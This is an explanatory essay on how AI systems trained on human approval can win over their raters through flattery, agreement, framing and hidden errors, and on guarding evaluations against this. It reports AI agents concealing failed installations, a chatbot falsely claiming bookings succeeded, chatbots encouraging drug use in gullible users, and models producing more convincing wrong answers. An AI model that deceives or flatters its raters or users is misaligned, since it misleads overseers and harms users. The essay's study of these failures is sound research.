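# How a capable AI system can influence the people who judge it, and how to guard an evaluation against it

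## What it means for a system to capture its raters

AI developers rely on human raters to score a system's answers or compare pairs of them. They use these ratings to train the system, to rank it against rivals and to help decide whether to release it. Ratings can rise because the system's work has improved, or because it has become better at pleasing, reassuring or steering the raters.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply says to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, then recommends one practice run and a rest. The advice is nearly the same, except that the warm reply also suggests picking out one or two main points. If we removed that suggestion and made the warm reply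 sound a little more confident, and a rater then gave it 4 out of 5 and the blunt reply 3, the advice would not explain the extra point.

Raters do respond to an answer's manner, though apparently not to every kind. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid that instruction from the crowdworkers who marked the errors. Compared with the researchers' own check of a sample, crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers. The evidence on warmth is weaker. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 804 people that varied how warm a reply sounded separately from whether it took the reader's side. Taking the reader's side raised the reply's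 rated quality, but warmth had no significant effect on it. So a rater like the one in the example could exist, though confidence may sway such a rater more than warmth does.

### Who rates, and what the ratings decide

Many raters are professionals. Lambert describes developers hiring them through data vendors, with long instruction documents and weekly deliveries, and says a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Academic researchers usually recruit crowdworkers. On public leaderboards, the raters are the service's users. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that periodically interrupts an ordinary chat to ask the user to compare the current model's reply with one from a randomly chosen competing model.

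Leaderboard votes also vary with the style of replies. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that the site's ranking changed when they controlled statistically for the length and formatting of replies. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added tone and emoji to the correction. Replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and after the correction Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking while Claude 3.7 rose. The votes compared answers that differed in content as well as tone, so some of the cheerful ones may have been better, as Arena acknowledges.

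Human judgement also bears on whether a system is safe to release. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers how to design evaluations so that raters' errors do not undermine the safety of deployed models. The institute also expects that when automated filters flag an AI agent's work, a person will have to confirm any costly response. That person is also a rater, judging the agent's conduct.

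The ratings with the most far-reaching effects are those used in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what people rate highly. Lambert describes it in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which stands in for the raters from then on. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

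A standard reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), and turns the gap between two numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If raters choose the warmer of two otherwise identical answers 64% of the time, a reward model that fits those choices will score the warmer answer higher by ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58. That difference doesn't show why the raters preferred it. Training then pushes the language model towards warmth as strongly as it would towards accuracy if raters had chosen the more accurate answer equally often. When another model makes the comparisons, the same weakness allows judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors.

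### A working definition

"Rater capture" is not an established technical term. Researchers write about sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism), about style bias and about over-optimisation of a reward model, and each of these covers part of the ground. The working definition is a change in ratings that the system's own behaviour causes and that does not reflect the quality being rated. As a difference, for a piece of work *w*:

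$$C(w) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid w, \text{system's presentation}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid w, \text{neutral presentation}]$$

Here *R* is the rating and 𝔼 denotes the average over the raters who might have received the job. If these raters would give the warm version of the presentation advice 4.1 on average and the plain version 3.4, then *C* is 0.7 points.

Random error averages out of this difference. A rater who clicks 2 when they meant 4 makes one score wrong, but over many ratings such slips affect both versions equally.

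A fixed bias also cancels out of the comparison, provided the system does nothing to exploit it. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Judges have this preference whether or not a system exploits it. If a system pads a wrong answer, the preference leads to capture, because raters will score the padded answer above the neutral version, which is the same answer without the padding. The rater's own condition works similarly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stressful or distressing work may shift raters' preferences over time. If it does, the shift will affect both versions alike, as long as raters judge them at the same stage of the job.

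Legitimate persuasion is harder to separate from capture. A system that cites a source or shows a test result gives the rater a reason for a higher score and deserves the credit. The formula accounts for this if the evidence counts as part of the work and so appears in both versions. Clear presentation is harder to classify, because good headings can raise the rating of a correct answer by making it easier to check, but can also make a wrong answer look as if someone had already checked it. A positive *C* on correct work is therefore ambiguous. Wrong answers are more informative, and an evaluator can identify them with a gold label, a trusted answer established independently of the raters. If the system's presentation raises the ratings of wrong answers as well as right ones, raters are responding to something other than correctness.

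The evaluator also has to choose the neutral version, and can choose it badly. In Arena's data, replies with a neutral tone lost to replies of every other tone except "negative". A flat rewrite may therefore be rated lower than the work deserves, and *C* would then overstate the capture. For the same reason, the evaluator needs to decide in advance what quality is being judged, since kindness is arguably part of a good answer to a frightened speaker but is not part of a good tax calculation.

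A system can capture its raters without intending to. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a project with DeepMind, reports on agents that learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. People approved of clips that looked like grasping, and training made such clips more common. The robot didn't need any idea of what an evaluator was. The neutral presentation here would be a second camera angle, from which the rating would fall sharply. OpenAI applied the same principle when it added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

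Selection can produce a system that captures its raters, even without training. A developer who tries several versions of a chatbot on users and keeps the one with the most votes will keep a charming version if charm wins votes. Experiments are needed to show how far training on approval has the same effect in language models. Hosking and colleagues saw a preliminary sign of it in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality.

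### Rapport, framing and attention

A system's behaviour can affect a rating through three channels. One is rapport, which means that the rater likes the system, trusts it or feels connected to it. A rater who has come to trust the system over twenty good answers may check the twenty-first less closely.

Framing means presenting the same work so that the rater judges it against a different expectation or story. A program that handles half the required cases looks poor when labelled a "solution" but respectable when labelled a "first prototype".

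Attention capture directs a rater's limited time towards some parts of the work and away from others. Lambert lists one known flaw of preference data as raters giving too much weight to the beginning of an answer, which can favour any system that puts its best material first.

The channels overlap. A confident tone builds trust and also leads raters to expect a correct answer. Asking raters to score each quality separately is not enough to contain the influence. Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that annotators form a first impression of the whole answer, which then influences each particular judgement.

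### How far a rater resembles a juror

Courts have long asked ordinary people to reach verdicts while skilled advocates try to win them over. Like jurors, raters often judge matters they could not investigate alone, using material that someone else selected. An advocate can also use rapport, framing and attention to influence a jury, as an AI system can with raters. Court procedures and research on juries are therefore worth studying for evaluators.

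The comparison has limits, and most of them make the rater's position look worse. A juror hears two sides, and each side's lawyer can question the other's witnesses. A judge decides what evidence the jury may hear and instructs it on the question it has to answer. The jurors then deliberate together. A rater often works alone and hears only from the system being judged, which does the work, describes it and answers any questions about it. Showing the rater two systems' replies side by side does not solve this, since neither reply points out the other's mistakes. A trial lawyer also faces a given jury only once, whereas RLHF repeatedly tests a system against a model of its raters' judgements and adjusts the system each time.

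Raters have some advantages over jurors, such as sometimes being able to run the code or look up a fact. The people in charge of an evaluation can also train raters, dismiss unreliable ones and slip in wrong answers to see who approves them, which a court could not easily do with a sitting jury. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give this freedom to intervene as one reason for optimism, because evaluators want good judgements and need not accept people's judgement as it comes.

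### The problem of systematic human error

Irving and Askell's larger concern was the plan to align AI systems, that is, to make them reliably do what people want, by asking people many questions and training on the answers. Unreliable answers would complicate this plan, and they gave four reasons to expect them: people have cognitive and ethical biases; they lack specialist knowledge; some questions take more reasoning than a person can do in the time available; and the correct answer to some questions depends on the community concerned. They expected the difficulty to grow as systems became more capable, because an advanced system may give plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to see. They distinguished this from deliberate deception, since a system trained on human judgements might have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best".

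"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" mainly proposes improving people's judgements through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. It describes debate as an amplifier. With a strong judge, honest arguments expose misleading ones, and the verdict is better than the judge could have reached alone. If the judge is weak, a debater's best strategy may be to exploit the judge's biases, which makes the errors worse. The paper suggests, as an intuition, that a threshold of judging ability separates these outcomes, and says that nobody knows which side of it people fall on.

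This is why Irving and Askell called for social scientists. They wanted experiments in which people played the AI debaters, on questions whose answers the experimenters knew and the judge did not. Their own informal trials show how easily a judge can err. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson judge sided with the debater who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realize this and so never corrected it. In the next trial, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

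AISI builds on that paper and describes the problem more formally as "systematic human error". It considers cases where the model knows more about the task than its raters do, the quality of an output is knowable in principle even if nobody can see it immediately, and the ratings feed back into the model. Its plainest example is code, since a person may be unable to tell whether a program will run by reading it. The errors it lists include limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. AISI treats the problem as one of mechanism design, which means finding rules and procedures that let fallible individuals produce good results together.

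Systematic human error is a wider category than capture because it includes mistakes that the system does nothing to provoke. One of AISI's open questions involves both. People without expertise can partly judge how far to trust an expert from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and AISI asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. They may, but if raters reward a signal and their ratings are used in training, the model can learn to produce that signal even when its answer is wrong, and the signal is then no longer evidence that the answer can be trusted.

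## Whether training on human approval teaches systems to win over raters

Training a system on human approval can turn a small error that many raters share into a strong tendency in the system. If raters slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference, and training can then amplify it.

Developers usually penalise a language model for drifting from its starting point, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best balance between score and drift, it changes the odds of answer *y*₁ over answer *y*₂ like this:

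$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Here π₀ and π are the model's probabilities before and after training. If raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 56% of the time, the gap in reward is ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. A model that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 56% of the time if β were 1, and 92% of the time if β were 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree.

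### How strongly raters favour agreement

A lean of that size is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset of human choices on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen when the others stayed equal. The strongest features changed it by about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

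The data rewarded both agreement and truth, so the net effect of training on it is hard to guess. Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, and found that some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased. They also used the reward model to pick the best of many candidate replies. The replies it picked were more truthful when they added a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, so at least part of the shortfall without the prompt came from what the reward model had learned to score highly.

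Agreement is often the right response, though, and counting agreeable replies doesn't separate deserved agreement from flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each reply validated it, in three datasets of human choices between replies. In the Anthropic data, people preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

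This weakens the idea that raters simply like being flattered, but some results are still worrying. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in the Arena votes was 23.4 points in favor of the more validating reply. In Community Alignment the gap was slightly negative, so those annotators tended to prefer the reply that validated less. The datasets differ in both questions and raters, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that raters who reward agreement for good reasons may still teach a model the broader lesson that agreement is rewarded.

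### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who aren't swayed by flattery can still reward the wrong behaviour if they see only part of the work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees some of what an AI agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the agent by the value they expect it to have delivered.

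In the paper's main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software toolkit that depends on it. The rater sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failed attempt leaves nothing in the log. The rater would deduct one more point for a hidden failure if they knew about it.

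Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. An agent that logs its errors delivers 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 points on average, and the rater estimates this correctly. An agent that hides its errors delivers 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. But when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation, which is worth −5, or installed only the driver, which is worth 1. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, they value such a log at −2, and so value hiding errors at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5.

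| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this rater's approval would therefore select the agent that hides its errors. The rater isn't especially gullible, since they suspected a hidden failure half the time. With these numbers, hiding errors gets more approval until the rater suspects a hidden failure more than 5/6 of the time (about 83%).

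Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. To define it, they compare the true value *G* of what happened with the value *G*<sub>obs</sub> that the rater would assign to it, and split the difference into an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A strategy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference strategy if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5.

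The second failure, overjustification, means giving up real value to correct a rater's low opinion. Formally, the strategy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and also a lower true value. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, and when a log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater is 90% sure that the agent hid a failed installation. Installing only the driver is the best choice and is worth 1 point, but this rater values it at −4.4. The rater values trying CUDA with full logging at −2.5, which is its true value, and trying it with errors hidden at about −2.9. Training would therefore select an agent that openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it has nothing to hide. Telling raters to be more suspicious could thus prevent deceptive inflation but cause overjustification.

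Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on approval picks a strategy that isn't truly the best. The proof assumes that the best strategy doesn't also look best to the rater and that the same events always look the same. A strategy's average apparent value is its true value plus its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. So if a strategy looks better than the best one but is worth less, its overestimation error must be larger or its underestimation error smaller.

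The theorem gives the direction of the problem but not its size. It assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who judge sensibly from their restricted view but don't know the agent's habits. A perfectly rational rater who knew that this agent always suppressed its errors would read an incomplete log correctly, and the gap between apparent and true value would disappear. Real raters probably know something about the agent's habits, especially if they judge many outputs from the same system.

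### The 2024 experiment with timed raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on people. They compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, hired through the freelance site Upwork, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

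The gold labels came from people who read the passages without a time limit, and from about 34 tests for each program. Raters judged outputs for 250 questions per task and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

For the passages, the researchers ran RLHF with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this stand-in because students in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests.

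| Source of the reward | Change in approval | False approval rate before RLHF | False approval rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, and the raters became worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. With the reward model based on judgements of arguments, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones, so they don't seem to have been lazy.

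Wen and colleagues also examined how the wrong outputs had changed. Both versions of the model invented evidence about the passages, but after RLHF the inventions were more believable and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Students resorted to their own simple tests, and wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of them.

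### What happened when the model could read the story

For a while, this looked like good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the training for the passage task. At first they reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so they checked the code.

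They found that the code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training would reward convincing arguments much more than accuracy.

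Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, to more than 70%. They tested this only on the passage task, with a general reward model trained on human preferences.

It is less clear that the missing text alone explains the original result. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the original pattern did not return. They took this as a sign that the 2024 result was fragile, which seems right, but the comparison doesn't show which change removed the original pattern. They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. This excludes a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat,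 which could still raise the false approval rate.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the part with human raters, so their result doesn't show how often people would approve the repaired model's remaining mistakes. They also didn't retrain the programming model, but they found that the original code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Still, they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

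That makes the programs the stronger half of the 2024 evidence, though still not very strong. Only ten students rated them, and the increase in the students' error rate just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). The reward was also based on two easy tests, so the experiment shows what happens when a developer rewards code for passing a superficial check. Many human ratings may be that superficial, but careful ones are not.

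The original authors replied that the flaws were deliberate, meant to imitate imperfect supervision, in which people with little time can't check a long source. They said they had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor rewarded deception directly. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentioned these choices and presented its training as standard practice.

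The reply has some merit, because reward models in real use may also lack what they need to check an answer. But it means the passage results show only what RLHF can do when the model and the reward model mostly can't determine the truth. They shouldn't be used to estimate its effect in a pipeline where the truth can be determined.

### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They have doubts about the case of paid annotators in a standard pipeline, and they treat feedback from ordinary users as a separate and more worrying case. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

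In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through. This is deceptive inflation in almost the same form as the hidden installation error.

In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users willing to reward it, and wrote hints of gullibility into the background descriptions of that 2%. The chatbot learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and an evaluator looking at average ratings would also have missed the problem.

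Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

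Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users' messages can reveal their opinions and weaknesses. Annotators lose some of this protection when they chat with the model themselves, as they did for the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed. An evaluation that relies on long conversations loses some of it too.

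None of these users were real, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The 2% figure shows that training can teach a system to exploit a very small group of users, but it does not measure how many real users belong to such a group.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

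Most pre-release checks looked good. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on real users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

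OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The failure of the A/B test is easier to understand. OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such tests, so the check before release relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up without being more useful would be likely to pass. The expert testers applied a different standard, and their warning turned out to be right. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such concerns even when the A/B results are good.

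### How much influence to expect

The evidence supports the claim that training on approval rewards a system for winning raters over when the answers they prefer aren't the best ones. Lang and colleagues' proof supports this under stated assumptions, experiments with simulated users show how far the effect can go, and the GPT-4o update suggests that it matters in a real product. The stronger claim, that standard RLHF with paid annotators makes wrong answers much more convincing, rests mainly on an experiment whose passage results no longer provide a usable estimate. Existing measurements don't establish how large the effect is in a well-built pipeline.

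An evaluator can still roughly estimate how likely a system is to have learned to win over raters by asking how the developer trained it. The evaluator has more reason to worry if the reward came from users' reactions, if the reward model couldn't check what it was scoring, or if the system could learn something about the person rating it. A reassuring answer doesn't replace measuring the false approval rate, and raters' approval shouldn't be the only evidence if the developer also trained the system on similar approval.

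## How rapport and agreement raise ratings

Training on approval amplifies raters' existing preferences, including one for systems that they like or that agree with them. Suppose a rater asks two versions of a chatbot about her plan to lend most of her savings to a friend. One calls the plan generous and well thought out. The other points out that she couldn't pay her own rent if the friend repaid late. She might score the agreeable version higher for several reasons. She may think it more competent because it reached the same conclusion she did. The pleasant exchange may raise her scores for unrelated qualities such as accuracy, which psychologists call the halo effect. Or she may notice that the advice was thin but feel awkward about marking down a chatbot that was nice to her.

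The evidence is strongest for agreement. Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect of warm wording on rated quality. They also asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. People whose side it took rated its replies about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, trusted its ability and integrity more, and were more willing to use it again. Participants often described the agreeable chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots had only echoed what they said.

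In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people imagined being the person in a dispute whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Participants, who didn't know the verdict, rated a reply that took their side above one that agreed with the forum. If we treat the forum's verdict as a rough gold label, they gave the higher mark to the wrong answer. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the same text higher when they thought a person had written it, but whom they thought had written it made no significant difference to how much it convinced them that they were right. Reminding raters that they are judging a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from this influence.

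Raters might have given supposedly human replies higher marks because they were reluctant to mark down a person or, equally, because they believed that people give better advice. None of these experiments separates these two explanations. Whether raters inflate an AI system's scores out of politeness is an open question.

Evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot's warmth creates a halo effect, raising people's ratings of its other qualities. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. People rated the more competent chatbots as warmer too, but an evaluator would worry more about warmth raising ratings of competence. Warmth could still affect ratings indirectly, because training a model to be warm may also make it more agreeable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic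 makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training makes models more sycophantic.

Some people prefer an agreeable system without thinking that its advice is more useful. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. They answered the question honestly, but an evaluator would be wrong to treat their choices as a measure of usefulness.

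### Four versions of one chatbot

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval but had no neutral condition, so their results can't show whether people reward agreement or punish disapproval. They found that people often read neutral replies as implicit approval. Naveed and Fain (2026) get closer to an answer in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* by comparing several degrees of agreement.

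The researchers created four personas from a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its standing instructions. The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona looked for ways the user might be right and raised doubts very gently. The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline had no persona instructions.

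Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through published tests. On general-knowledge questions that contained no opinion from the user, all four scored between 53% and 55%, so the instructions had hardly affected the model's ability to answer. Their scores differed much more on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, when a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers and arguing for different ones. By the end, the objective persona had 81.9% of its answers correct and the baseline had 59.6%.

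For the ratings, 200 people each talked with one persona about three policy questions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated the persona on five-point scales. The table shows these ratings beside the test results and gives respect and satisfaction as adjusted differences from the objective persona.

| Persona | Replies that validated the user | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
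|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 78.4% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective persona less than the baseline, rating it 3.73 on average against 4.26. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly above the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust, and the baseline had the highest average satisfaction and trust. The baseline already validated users in more than three-quarters of its replies to the test prompts, and with averages above 4 out of 5, it had little room to improve.

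The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so it was probably closer to Naveed and Fain's baseline than to their hard-sycophantic persona. Both experiments fit the idea that people rate a system lower when it is less agreeable than they are used to, but rate it little or no higher when it is more agreeable.

However, the accuracy figures come from TruthfulQA, and the discussions that people rated had no correct answers, so nobody in this study knowingly preferred a false statement to a true one. The instructions also changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so some people may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If it was brusque, a low mark for respect was fair, and the working definition would not count that as capture. People may also dislike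 becoming less sure of themselves. Their confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, though the overall difference between personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

Naveed and Fain also tested whether the personas gave useful help. In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person got feedback from one persona at least twice and then revised the drafts. An AI grader that didn't know which persona had helped scored the emails from 0 to 5. Average scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points in every group, and final quality did not differ significantly between groups. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words to a draft, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic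 one, but the extra words had no detectable benefit. For short emails, then, the objective persona's feedback was about as good as the others', though a harder task might have shown a difference.

### When an agreeable adviser improves decisions

A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear does not necessarily make their decisions worse. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), ordinary chatbots moved people away from the direction they were already leaning. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbots to push people further in that direction.

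About 1,500 people each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or working out a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning and then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot first, usually for about three minutes. The chatbot had either an ordinary prompt or an extra instruction to help the person feel confident in their leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann defined polarisation as the gap between the average choice of people leaning up (towards giving more money, for example) and that of people leaning down. The effect of a conversation is the change in that gap:

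$$\Delta = (U_{\text{chat}} - D_{\text{chat}}) - (U_{\text{no chat}} - D_{\text{no chat}})$$

Here *U* and *D* are the two groups' average choices, in standard deviations. The gap between them was 1.03 without a conversation and about 0.81 after talking to the ordinary chatbot, so Δ was −0.22. The ordinary chatbot drew people away from their leanings even though, on average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported those leanings. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations were supportive and the gap was about 1.00, not significantly different from the gap without a conversation.

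The likely explanation is that even a flattering adviser passes on information. Someone leaning towards a choice has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so a few reasons against it can influence them more than a larger number in favour. The accuracy results support this explanation, since errors on tasks with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot.

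People also didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were slightly less inclined to ask for it again. These differences are tiny. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 had a larger effect, raising usefulness ratings by 0.18 points.

This can be true even though agreement also wins undeserved approval, because Naveed and Fain's ratings record what people thought of the chatbot, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is about what people did next. A chatbot can earn a high rating by being agreeable and still mention the one fact that improves the decision. Neither team found that making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic raised its ratings. Naveed and Fain did find that a less agreeable version got lower ratings, but Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test one.

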